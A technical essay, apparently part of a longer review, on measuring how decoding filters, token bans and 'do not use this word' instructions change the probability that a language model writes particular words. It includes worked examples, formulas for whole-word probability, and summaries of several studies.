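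A word's total frequency may not fall even when a filter excludes it from most passages. Another example with invented numbers uses a single-token word in ten passages. The filter removes every token with a probability below 0.03 and keeps 90% of the total probability in each passage, so it divides each surviving probability by 0.9.

| Passages | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
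| 1 | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.001 each | 0 each |
| Sum over all ten | 0.385 | 0.389 |

The sum is the expected number of times the word appears if the model continues each passage once. This number has risen slightly, even though coverage is only 0.3. The seven passages that lost the word had contributed only 0.035 expected uses, and rescaling in the other three added 0.039.

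Another word could have the same coverage and lose much more of its frequency. If its probability were 0.04 in three passages and 0.029 in the other seven, its expected uses would fall 59%, from 0.323 before filtering to 0.133 afterwards. The WCS is 0.3 for both words because it measures the share of passages affected, while the loss of frequency depends on how much of the word's probability was in those passages. If a filter keeps the same share Z of the total probability in every passage, the word becomes more frequent whenever the passages where it survives held more than a share Z of its expected uses before filtering.

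For a filter with a fixed probability floor, such as epsilon sampling, the fraction of a word's expected uses lost over the tested passages is at most 1 − WCS. The floor removes the word only where its probability is lowest, so the passages where it survives hold at least their proportional share of its uses, and rescaling the remaining probabilities can only increase those uses. With top-p, the loss can exceed 1 − WCS because the cutoff moves. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.04 in one passage, where another token has 0.955, and 0.002 in a second, where the distribution is flat enough for the word to survive. Top-p at 0.95 removes it from the first and keeps it in the second. Here 1 − WCS is 0.5, but the word loses about 95% of its expected uses.

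The forced-path audit records the probabilities that would show which case applies to each of the 100 words, but the WCS doesn't use them.

Awad and colleagues could still be right that usage falls by more than the tested passages suggest, because the audit covers only places where a writer used the word. Suppose the model also gives the first word a probability of 0.0001 at 2,000 other positions, all of which the filter cuts. Those positions add 0.2 expected uses before filtering, so the total falls from 0.585 to 0.389, or by about a third. It is less clear how many of these uses anyone would miss. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that models underestimated well-formed sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated ill-formed sequences made by altering rare ones. The models in that study are old by now, but if the pattern persists, part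 of the tail probability that a filter cuts belongs to words that would be wrong in that position.

The arithmetic also assumes that the passage stays the same, but when a model writes freely, each token it picks changes what follows. Khanbayov and Kurban ran Qwen3-1.7B on 200 school mathematics problems with min-p at 0.05 and with top-p at 0.95 to measure how quickly the two filters lead to different texts. They linked the random draws so that both runs produced the same tokens for as long as possible. Within 256 tokens, 73% of the pairs had diverged, and within 1,024 tokens, 93.5% had. An audit of fixed passages can't detect when a filter makes a word rarer by leading the text away from passages where that word is likely. This can happen even if the filter raises the probability of every token it keeps.

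### When the exclusion rate matches the removed probability

A different weakness of the exclusion rate is that it largely reflects how strict the filter is. Across five open models, Garcés Arias and colleagues compared the average share of human tokens each filter excluded with the average share of the model's probability it removed.

| Rule and setting | Human tokens excluded | Probability removed |
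|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 18% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 29.6% | 28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% |
| Eta, ε = 0.002 | 6.8% | 6% |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 54.9% | 54% |

Top-p removes slightly less probability than its setting suggests because the last token it keeps usually pushes the total above p. Locally typical sampling, in the last row, keeps tokens whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy, so it sometimes discards the most probable token. The two columns agree for this rule too, which suggests that the match depends little on how a filter chooses its tokens.

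A perfectly calibrated model would produce this match. Calibration here means that, of all the tokens the model gives a 4% probability, about 4% turn out to be the token a human wrote. A filter that removes 8% of such a model's probability would exclude 8% of human tokens. An 8% exclusion rate is therefore not evidence that a filter is biased against human word choices, because the rate would be the same if the model predicted human writing as well as possible.

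An overall match doesn't establish that the model is calibrated, as Garcés Arias and colleagues say. Suppose a filter removes 5% of the probability at easy positions and 15% at hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If human tokens fall outside the kept set 10% of the time at both, that rate matches the average probability removed, even though the model is overconfident at the easy positions and underconfident at the hard ones.

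Real models show signs of uneven errors. In all twelve settings that Garcés Arias and colleagues list, the filter excluded slightly more human tokens than the removed probability would predict, and in nine of them the gap is too large to be rounding error. This points to mild overconfidence. Ravfogel and colleagues found stronger overconfidence in the older OPT models, particularly where the human had written a function word. The models concentrated their probability on a few function words, while writers used a wider range. Lowering p can't correct all of this error, because the kept set always has at least one token, and that token alone can have more than 0.9 of the probability. Ravfogel and colleagues also corrected p according to the entropy at each position. The resulting text scored about the same as ordinary top-p text on two automatic measures of similarity to human writing, so the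 miscalibration may matter more for single words than for overall quality.

The match also doesn't show which tokens in the tail fit the context. A model could give the tail 8% of its probability, half on fitting words and half on nonsense, while human writers choose fitting words from that tail 8% of the time. The exclusion rate would equal the removed probability, but the model would give the fitting words 4% when they should get 8%.

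The WCS audit looks only at positions where a writer used a moderately rare word, and even a perfectly calibrated model would score badly there. Suppose the probabilities in the running example matched human writers' choices exactly. Top-p at 0.9 would remove 7% of the probability, and writers would choose one of the removed words 7% of the time. But if a researcher kept only the cases where the writer chose the target word, the filter would exclude it every time. A low WCS therefore partly results from how the audit selects positions.

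### Results that flip at the cutoff

In the running example, the four tokens ahead of the target hold 0.93 of the probability. Top-p at 0.93 excludes the target, while top-p at 0.94 keeps it at about 4.1%. A tiny change in the model can have the same effect. Top-p at 0.95 keeps a word if the tokens ahead of it hold 0.949 of the probability, but excludes it if they hold 0.951. The yes-or-no test records this shift of 0.002 as a complete loss, yet misses much larger changes in the probabilities of words that stay in the kept set.

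Some of these flips may come from how the test is run rather than from the model. Raw scores drift slightly with the number of texts processed together, so a word very close to the cutoff could pass in one run and fail in the next. Khanbayov and Kurban processed their texts one at a time for this reason. Researchers must also decide how to treat tokens with equal probability at the cutoff. Garcés Arias and colleagues give all tied tokens the lowest rank in their group, so a tie across the boundary counts as an exclusion, while Khanbayov and Kurban order tied tokens by their position in the vocabulary. The choice hardly matters if ties are rare, and Garcés Arias and colleagues found none across the boundary at k = 10 or k = 50 in the GPT-2 part of their analysis.

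A larger problem is that the WCS counts all exclusions the same. If the most likely token has a probability of 50%, min-p at 0.1 removes every token below 5%, including a word at 3% and a word at one in a million. Without the filter, the first would appear about 30,000 times in a million draws and the second about once. The filter causes the loss of the 3% word, but the model had already made the other word negligible. The WCS records a zero for both, so a loss caused by the model can be counted as one caused by the filter.

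*GRAFT* (2026) describes a clear case of such an internal loss in continuous diffusion language models. These models start from noise, gradually refine a numerical representation of the text, and then use a converter to turn it into words. The converter recovered the correct word at all 124,212 positions when it received clean representations of human text. The component that removes the noise lost the rare words. It was wrong 2 to 2.9 times as often as the converter on the rarest words, compared with 1.0 to 1.9 times on common words, and no sampler setting restored the rare words. Ordinary language models work differently, but they have the same problem when a word has almost no probability before filtering. Loosening the filter makes the word possible but not noticeably more common.

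### How the number of passages changes the count

The estimate for Gemma-4-E4B-it already suggested that the number of "erased" words depends on how many passages each word gets. The general rule is simple. If a word is reachable in a share r of all suitable passages and a researcher draws n of them at random, the chance that the word looks erased is

P(erased) = (1 − r)ⁿ.

| True share of passages where the word is reachable | 10 passages | 30 passages | 100 passages |
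|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Adding passages to a sample can only take words off the erased list. Two studies with the same model and filter would therefore report different shares of erased words if one used ten passages per word and the other a hundred. By contrast, more passages make the WCS more precise without pushing it in a particular direction.

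Ten failures in ten passages are also weak evidence about a single word. At 95% confidence, the word could still be reachable in up to 26% of passages. Thirty failures in thirty passages lower that limit to about 10%. To support the claim that a word is reachable in less than 1% of suitable passages, a researcher would need about 300 passages, all of them failures.

### What a zero guarantees

For a single passage, a zero is much stronger evidence than sampling can provide. If the filter excludes one of the word's tokens, no number of attempts from that passage with those settings will produce the word through that sequence of tokens. A researcher who drew 3,000 continuations without seeing the word could conclude only that its probability is probably below one in a thousand.

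The guarantee covers only the sequence of tokens tested. A model might still build "sylvan" from smaller tokens that all pass the filter, or produce it a few words later, after a different phrase. Changing the temperature, filter or prompt also requires a new test.

The test also takes little compute. The model processes the passage and the word once, without generating anything, and the software can calculate the result for many filters from the same stored probabilities. Top-k requires the token's rank, min-p the ratio of its probability to the highest one, and top-p the combined probability of the tokens ranked ahead of it. With the raw scores, a researcher can also recalculate all of these at another temperature.

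Storing these values instead of only a yes or no also removes much of the problem at the cutoff. Ravfogel and colleagues recorded something similar for each human token: the total probability of all tokens at least as likely as the one the human wrote. For the target word in the running example, this total is 0.97, including 0.93 from the tokens ranked above it. From the 0.93, a reader can tell that the word survives at any higher top-p setting, narrowly at 0.94 and comfortably at 0.99.

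## Computing the probability of a word and its change

The forced-path audit records a probability for each token of "sylvan", but no single one of these tells a researcher how likely the model is to write the whole word. That takes the word probability, which is the probability that the next complete word is the target. Rana defines it for the first word of a model's answer:

P(w | c) = Σ P(t(v) | c) · P(end | c, t(v)).

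Here w is the target word and c is the text so far. The sum runs over the variants v of the word: as given, in lower case, with a capital first letter, and in all capitals, each with and without a space in front. The first factor is the probability of t(v), the tokens into which the tokenizer normally splits the variant. The second is the probability that the word ends there, meaning that the next token doesn't start with a letter or digit.

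### A two-token word, step by step

When a sentence has reached "they walked through the", the token "syl" (with a leading space) has a probability of 0.004 and "van" then has a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier example. The two tokens in sequence therefore have a probability of 0.004 × 0.9 = 0.0036. After "sylvan", the tokens that end the word have a combined probability of 0.98.

The capitalised form starts with a different token, so its probability needs a separate calculation. After "Sylvan", the model gives "ia" a probability of one half, because Sylvania is a brand of light bulb.

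| Variant | First token | Second token | Word ends | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sylvan" | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.00353 |
| "Sylvan" | 0.0005 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.00015 |
| Sum | | | | 0.00368 |

The model would write the word next about once in 270 attempts. Adding the products is correct because the next word can't be both "sylvan" and "Sylvan". Rana's first version added up overlapping variants and capped the total at 1. In the corrected version, each variant is a distinct complete word, and a separate check compares the results with the frequencies in sampled answers.

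The table leaves out variants without a leading space. Rana needs them because a model's answer can begin without a space. In the middle of a sentence, such a token would attach to the previous word and produce "thesylvan", so an audit of running text should drop these variants except after an opening quotation mark or a hyphen.

### Where the word ends

Many studies compute a word's probability by just multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, show why this is wrong with the words "mat" and "matron". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so under this method "matron" could never be more probable than "mat", even after "I was a", where only "matron" makes sense. The probabilities of different words can also add up to more than 1. If a model were certain of "mat" and then certain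 of "ron", both words would get a probability of 1.

The cause is that these tokens carry the space at their front, so a word's end becomes visible only when the next token arrives. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same problem independently. They note that a tokenizer that marks the ends of words generally avoids it, but that the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral mark the beginnings. Both pairs of researchers arrived at the same correction:

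P(w | c) = P(t | c) · P(boundary | c, t) / P(boundary | c).

A boundary means that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. The denominator is the probability of a boundary after the word before the target. After "the", a model gives some probability to tokens that would turn it into "theory" or "them". Those continuations shouldn't count when a researcher asks about the next word, because "the" is then taken as finished. If they have 2% of the probability, the example's 0.00368 becomes 0.00368/0.98, or about 0.00375. Rana's formula has no denominator because there is no earlier word to continue at the start of an answer.

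Researchers who study reading rely on word probabilities because less predictable words take longer to read. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved predictions of reading times, while Oh and Schuler found that it made them slightly worse on two of the same datasets. Oh and Schuler suspect the difference comes from the statistical models.

The chance that the word ends after the token could matter much more for a suppressed word. Suppose a tokenizer builds "Parisian" from "Paris" and "ian", and a user tells a model not to write "Paris". Without the instruction, the token "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 and the word ends there 95% of the time, so the word "Paris" has a probability of 0.57. With the instruction, the token has a probability of 0.50, but the model continues to "Parisian" 90% of the time, so the word's probability is only 0.05. The instruction lowers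 the token's probability by a sixth but the word's by more than nine tenths.

The Word Coverage Score (WCS) also doesn't check whether a word can end after its last token, because it checks only the word's own tokens. If "ron" has a probability of 0.95 after "mat", top-p at 0.9 keeps only "ron". The text then can't contain "mat" as a complete word there, but the audit still records "mat" as reachable. To find a word's probability under real decoding settings, a researcher has to apply the filter at every step, including the one after the word's last token.

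Researchers also have to decide what ends a word. Under Rana's rule, "Paris's" and "Paris-based" both count as uses of "Paris". Pimentel and Meister point out that separating words only at white space gives different probabilities from separating them at punctuation as well. Researchers can use either definition, provided they apply the same one to the reference and the suppressed model.

### What the formula leaves out

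A model can spell the same word with different tokens. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that always splits "sampler" into "sam" and "pler". If a model instead generates "sa", "mp" and "ler", the reader sees the same word. The softmax gives every such split some probability, so the exact probability of a spelling is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits.

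For a long text, nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of splits grows exponentially with length. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that the sum reflects a model's ability better than a single split does. They estimated it by importance sampling, which draws some splits at random and weights each one to correct for its chance of being drawn. A single word has few enough splits for a program to score them all. A string of n characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, so "sylvan" with its leading space has at most 64.

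For most words, summing over all possible splits into tokens changes the probability little. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated this sum for GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model. It usually improved the log-probability of a text by less than 0.5%, and by 2% at most. One would expect a small change because ordinary models learn from one fixed split of each text, unlike those in *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (2025), which learn from the sum over all splits.

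The normal split misses more of the probability for rare words, which are the words that matter in studies of lost vocabulary. In Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues estimated that the normal split held more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of words. It held between 90 and 99% for words such as "warships" and "redemption", and less than half for the hardest 0.7%, such as "semiaquatic" and "temnospondyls". Most of the WCS target words are more like "warships" than "temnospondyls", so using only the normal split probably understates their probability by less than 10%.

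Other splits matter more after a token ban. If they account for 0.1% of the 0.00368 probability of "sylvan", that is about 4 in a million, which is negligible without a ban. But banning the usual first tokens of both "sylvan" and "Sylvan" leaves at most about that much, so the word becomes extremely rare instead of impossible. Truncation usually removes these splits too, because their tokens tend to be even less probable than the normal ones.

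The formula also counts only one form of a word, so the probability of "precipitated" doesn't include that of "precipitate", nor "colour" that of "color". A researcher who wants to count every form can add their probabilities, since the next word can only be one of them. Whether to include synonyms depends on the researcher's purpose. If "sylvan" becomes rarer and "wooded" more common, the model has lost some vocabulary but can still express the idea. A researcher concerned about shrinking vocabulary would measure "sylvan" alone, while one who wants a model to stop revealing a fact needs to include every wording that would reveal it.

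### Surprisal and length normalisation

Researchers often report the surprisal of a word instead of its probability:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | c).

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The probability of 0.00368 for "sylvan" corresponds to 8.1 bits. Surprisal turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so it shows how much each token contributes. For the lower-case variant, "syl" contributes 7.97 bits, "van" 0.15 and the end of the word 0.03, so almost all of the surprisal comes from the first token.

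Length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

P_norm = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

Perplexity is one divided by this mean. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the measures used to check whether a model has forgotten something. The mean makes long and short answers comparable, whereas the product is smaller for a long answer merely because it has more factors.

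For a single word, though, the geometric mean of the token probabilities doesn't measure how often the model writes the word. The two tokens of "sylvan" have a geometric mean of √0.0036 = 0.06, which is nearly 17 times their joint probability. The result also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model represents a word as a single token with probability 0.0036, while another needs four tokens with probabilities 0.0036, 1, 1 and 1. Both models write the word equally often, but the geometric mean is 0.0036 for the first and 0.245 for the second.

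Averaging over tokens also shrinks changes. If the second model's first token becomes a hundred times less likely, the score falls only from 0.245 to 0.077, a factor of about three. Chirkova and colleagues divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, which removes the dependence on the tokenizer but still averages the loss over the whole string.

### Rank as a halfway measure

A token's rank gives more information than a yes-or-no result but less than a probability. It distinguishes the second most likely token from the two-hundredth, but it doesn't show how much more likely one is than the other. Qiu and colleagues explain that rank is appealing because token probabilities vary so widely that their averages are unstable, while ranks are spread more evenly.

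Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, use ranks to check whether a model has unlearned private data such as email addresses. They argue that it isn't enough to push a secret token out of first place, because someone who samples repeatedly from the top k tokens may still get it. For a token t with rank r, their capped rank score is

Score@k(t) = r/k if r < k, and 1 otherwise.

A secret usually has several tokens, and an attacker needs all of them. Ashuach and colleagues therefore edit only the two rarest tokens of each secret and score the secret by whichever of the two is harder to find:

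Efficacy@k = the highest Score@k among the edited tokens.

For "sylvan", where "syl" had rank 30 and "van" had rank 1, the scores at k = 100 are 0.30 and 0.01, so Efficacy@100 is 0.30. Once "syl" falls to rank 100 or lower, its score is 1, whether its rank is 100 or 50,000.

Very different sets of such scores can have the same average. On email addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised, the REVS method reached an average Efficacy@100 of about 60 out of 100. The harder token could typically rank around 60. It could equally be outside the top 100 for 60% of the addresses and near the top for the other 40%, which would be much worse for the people who own those addresses. The share of addresses that reach a score of 1 would distinguish the two cases.

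Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the rank of each token in a word. For "sylvan" it is (1/30 + 1/1)/2, or about 0.52, and nearly all of that comes from the easily predicted second token. A fall from first to second place halves a token's contribution, while a one-place fall much further down the list hardly changes it. Exposure compares the rank of the correct content with that of alternatives. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a rank-based variant of the truth ratio, which compares the likelihoods of right and wrong answers.

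All rank measures can miss a large change in probability. In the earlier example, the target word had a probability of 0.04, behind four tokens at 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06 and ahead of thirty at 0.001 each. If training moves nine tenths of the target's probability to the leading token, the leader rises to 0.536 and the target falls to 0.004, but the target is still fifth. Its Score@100 stays at 0.05, its reciprocal rank stays at 0.2, and top-k at k = 5 still keeps it, although the model now writes the word a tenth as often.

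A small change in probability can also cause a large change in rank. If the target had started at 0.0011 and fallen to 0.0009, it would have dropped from fifth place to thirty-fifth, because the thirty tail tokens lie between those two values. Rank is therefore most useful when the decoder uses ranks, as top-k does.

### Four ways to state a change

If p₀ is the word's probability under the reference and p₁ is its probability afterwards, a researcher can state the change in at least four ways. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 is larger than a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 by some of these measures but not by others.

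| Measure | Formula | 0.90 to 0.45 | 0.002 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₀ − p₁ | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | p₁/p₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-ratio | log₂(p₁/p₀) | −1 | −1 |
| Change in log-odds | ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) | −2.40 | −0.69 |

The difference, which Rana uses, counts how many appearances a word loses, which is 450 in a thousand draws for the first word and one in a thousand for the second. It suits questions such as how often users will see a forbidden word. But a word that starts at a probability of 0.002 can lose at most 0.002, so we can learn almost nothing about a vocabulary's rare words from an average of differences over the whole vocabulary.

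The ratio treats the two falls as equal, since each word is now half as frequent as before. This is the natural scale for the worry that ordinary vocabulary is disappearing. The log-ratio contains the same information, but lets us add successive changes. If an instruction halves a word's probability and a lower temperature halves it again, the base-2 log-ratios are −1 and −1, for a total of −2.

The change in a word's log-odds measures how strongly something raised or lowered the word's score. If the other tokens keep their raw scores and the temperature is 1, adding a bias b to a single-token word's score changes its log-odds by exactly b. Lowering a word's probability from 0.90 to 0.45 therefore takes a bias of −2.40, while lowering one from 0.002 to 0.001 takes only −0.69. When a word is at 0.90, the other tokens share only 0.10 of the probability, so a small bias barely changes the word's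 probability. For rare words, the change in log-odds nearly equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

Averaging log-ratios over passages can make a word seem less common when its expected use has risen. Suppose a word's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22 in one passage and falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 in another. The average base-2 log-ratio is −1.59, which corresponds to the word being a third as common as before. But its expected uses over the two passages have risen by 9.5%, from 0.201 to 0.2201. The ratio of these totals measures the change in how often readers will meet the word, which can differ from the change in a typical passage that the average log-ratio describes.

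Small changes can also be hidden by numerical drift when a computer processes several texts together. Rana ran the model in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, and compared the probabilities for the same prompt in different batches. The median difference was 0.003, and the largest of 250 was 0.18. The median is three times the fall from 0.002 to 0.001, but the noise around such small probabilities is probably much smaller than the median, because an error in the raw scores changes a small probability roughly in proportion to its size. A claim about a change this small still needs repeated runs or a more precise number format.

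### When some of the probabilities are zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the filter excludes the word in even one passage, the average log-ratio is also minus infinity. Replacing zero with a tiny constant doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on the constant. If a word falls from 0.02 to zero, the log-ratio is −14.3 with a constant of one in a million and −34.2 with one in a trillion. Averaging only over the passages where the filter keeps the word doesn't work either, because truncation can only raise the probabilities of the words it keeps. A filter that removed a word from 99 passages in 100 would appear to have made it more common.

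A full account therefore needs two numbers, one for the excluded cases and one for the rest. No one appears to have published a graded version of the WCS. The "coverage" that Li and colleagues use is a graded quantity, but it measures how much probability a set of whole outputs holds, not how available a chosen word is. The two-part score below is therefore a new construction, and nobody has yet tested it on real models. Its parts are

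X = Σ p₀ over the excluded passages / Σ p₀ over all passages,

S = Σ p₁ over the surviving passages / Σ p₀ over the surviving passages.

X is the share of the word's expected uses that the exclusions destroy, and S is the factor by which the remaining uses grow or shrink. Together they give the overall change:

Σ p₁ / Σ p₀ = (1 − X) · S.

Comparing two changes to the earlier ten-passage example shows what the score adds. The word's expected uses came to 0.385, and a probability floor excluded it from seven passages that had together contributed 0.035 of that total. A hypothetical round of training instead cuts the word's probability to a quarter in every passage, without excluding it from any.

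| | Probability floor | Training |
|---|---|---|
| WCS afterwards | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| X, share of uses excluded | 9% | 0% |
| S, change among survivors | × 1.11 | × 0.25 |
| Overall change in expected uses | × 1.01 | × 0.25 |

Training greatly reduces the word's frequency and the floor has little effect on it, although the WCS gives the opposite impression. The table should still include the WCS, because X alone does not show that the word is now impossible in most of the places where a writer used it.

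A few passages with high probabilities can dominate both sums in the score S, so the median log-ratio among the survivors is also useful. If the reference itself uses a filter, p₀ can be zero in some passages. Those where the word is impossible under both conditions show no change, and those where only the new condition allows it show a gain, so the two kinds need separate counts.

### What access the measures need

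To calculate a word's probability exactly, a researcher needs the complete next-token distribution at each position of the word and at the position after it, and must be able to insert tokens that the model didn't choose. "Sylvan" requires three distributions for the lower-case variant and two more for the capitalised one, since both follow the same passage and so share the first distribution. Anyone who can download a model's weights can get these distributions. Closed commercial models are harder to measure because, as Awad and colleagues note, their interfaces return only text or a few top scores.

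The top few scores can be enough for a yes-or-no test even when they don't give the target's probability. Suppose an interface returns the five most likely tokens at T = 1, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, and the target is not among them. The target's probability is then at most 0.03, and the listed tokens add up to 0.96, so top-k at 5, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.1 would each exclude it. But its probability could still be 0.02 or 0.00002.

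Some interfaces also accept a bias on chosen tokens. If the returned probabilities include the effect of that bias, a researcher can raise a hidden token until it appears on the list and then calculate backwards. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by exp(b), so if q is the probability that the interface returns, the original odds are

p/(1 − p) = exp(−b) · q/(1 − q).

If a token has a returned probability of 0.13 with a bias of 5, its original probability was about 0.001. This calculation is wrong if the service computes the reported values before it applies the bias. The researcher also needs to know whether the service computes them before or after it applies the temperature and the filter, because a token missing from a filtered list may have a probability of zero.

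If an interface returns only text, the researcher has to estimate the word's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the word appears. The count includes every capitalisation and every way of splitting the word into tokens, and it reflects whatever settings the provider uses. But if "sylvan" never appears, the researcher can't tell whether a filter excluded it or the model gave it a very low probability.

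## Words suppressed by an instruction or a ban

People who forbid a model to use a word usually check the result by counting violations, the outputs in which the word still appears. This works with any model, even one that returns only text. But the count doesn't distinguish a word the model nearly wrote from one it would never have written. Two studies from 2026 recorded probabilities as well as violations, one for one-word answers and the other for the party game Taboo.

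### Forbidding the obvious answer

Each of Rana's 2,500 prompts has one natural one-word answer, such as "Jupiter" for "The largest planet in our solar system is" or "hatch" for "Don't count your chickens before they". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each prompt 16 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, with an added instruction not to use that word. About 23% of the 40,000 answers contained the forbidden word.

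The rate depends heavily on the word's prior probability P₀, which is its word probability when the prompt contains no such instruction.

| Prior probability P₀ | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4 to 6.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8 to 18.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5 to 26.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3 to 25.9% |
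| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3 to 46.7% |

Rana summarises the rise with a logistic curve,

P(violation) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + 2.76 · P₀))),

where a is a constant. As P₀ goes from 0 to 1, the odds of a violation grow by a factor of exp(2.76), or about 16. The curve describes the averages well enough, apart from the flat stretch in the middle, but it predicts single answers poorly. Its pseudo-R² is 0.165, on a scale where 0 is no better than quoting the overall 23% every time and 1 is certainty about each answer. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably call an event with a 44% chance. The rest comes from large differences between prompts with the same prior probability, which become visible once the word's probability under the instruction is known.

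### The probability before and after

Rana computes the word's probability a second time with the instruction in the prompt, calls it P₁, and takes the difference P₀ − P₁. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's greedy answer under the instruction contains the word. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 were failures.

Among the prompts with a prior probability of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the 465 successes and 0.19 in the 438 failures. The final probability therefore averaged 0.10 or less in the successes and between 0.61 and 0.81 in the failures. The 43.9% in the table is an average over these two very different groups. The instruction nearly eliminated the word in about half of these prompts and had little effect in the rest.

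This gap is easy to overinterpret, because greedy decoding picks the word only if its probability under the instruction is high. Suppose ten words all start at 0.95, and the instruction leaves them at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If each word has one rival answer, greedy decoding picks the word whenever its probability is above 0.5. The five successes then lose 0.70 on average and the five failures 0.20, even though the groups differ only in their final probabilities. Rana acknowledges the problem and notes that comparing words with similar prior probabilities doesn't remove it. The observed gap of 0.71 is larger than the 0.50 in this example, so the real probabilities lie closer to the extremes.

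In failures with a low prior probability, the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. This average also partly reflects how failure is defined. A word that starts below 0.2 seldom becomes the model's first choice unless something raises its probability, so these failures are mostly cases where the instruction made the word more likely. The increases are real, but 0.41 is not the typical effect of forbidding an unlikely word.

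A breakdown of all 2,500 prompts gives a fairer picture.

| Effect of the instruction on the word's probability | 624 failures | 1,876 successes |
|---|---|---|
| It rose | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| It stayed the same or fell by up to 0.1 | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| It fell by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |

Counting violations means crediting the instruction with all 1,876 successes, but in nearly half of them the word's probability didn't fall by more than 0.1. Many of these words were probably unlikely even without the instruction. The count also combines the 249 failures in which the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not enough, with the 170 in which it raised it. Like any measure based on differences, the 0.1 threshold misses drops in the probability of words that were already rare.

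### First token against whole word

Rana's analysis of the model's internals uses only the first token of each forbidden word. For successes with a high prior probability, the first token still had a probability of 0.22 under the instruction, while the whole word had at most 0.10.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The whole-word figure adds up several spellings, which can only increase it, so if both averages cover the same prompts, at least 0.12 must belong to answers that begin with the same token but continue differently, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "Parisian". A model that may not give "Au" as the symbol for gold might answer "Aurum". Only 1,071 of the 2,500 forbidden words are a single token in their preferred spelling, and a first piece such as "Au" can begin many words. Tracking only first tokens would make the word seem at least twice as likely under the instruction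 as it really was.

### Where the instruction takes effect

To find where in the network the instruction acts, Rana ran 250 of the prompts with and without it, then copied the model's internal state from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. In the first 18 of the 28 layers, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In the last two, it raised the probability by 0.24 to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by 0.11 to 0.14 in failures. Copying the state after the last layer reproduces the output without the instruction, so that result only repeats the difference between the two runs. The changes a few layers earlier are more informative and suggest that the instruction's effect on the answer develops late in the computation.

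The paper's first version attributed 87.5% of failures to the model attending more to the forbidden word than to the words "do not". The corrected version also examined the successes and found the same attention pattern in 92.6% of them, compared with 89.6% of failures, so the pattern can't explain why the model fails. Rana also found other errors and reran every experiment. The work still has a single author and covers one model of modest size, and one-word answers leave the model little room to avoid a forbidden word by rephrasing.

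### Avoiding the word but not the subject

In longer texts, a model can avoid a forbidden word and keep writing about the same thing. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B describe scenes with and without instructions such as "Do not mention white bear". The model named the concept in 10.0% of the descriptions written without an instruction and in none of those written with one. Their analyses of suppression excluded outputs that named the concept, so the zero may partly reflect that choice. Yet the descriptions written under the instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity score (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021), a weak effect.

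Their experiment is also relevant to Rana's advice not to name the forbidden word. When the instruction only described the concept ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), the text moved towards the concept by the same 0.012. Leaving out the name may still help against outright violations, since in many of the failures Rana reports, naming the word raised its probability, but nobody has tested this on Rana's prompts.

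*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI companion in actual use, whose instructions banned poetic language and listed particular words. Per character of text, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer than in texts the same system wrote without those instructions. Sensory words that weren't on the list remained 2.1 to 2.2 times as frequent as in the users' own messages. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of texts served different purposes, but a count of the listed words alone would have suggested the poetic style was gone.

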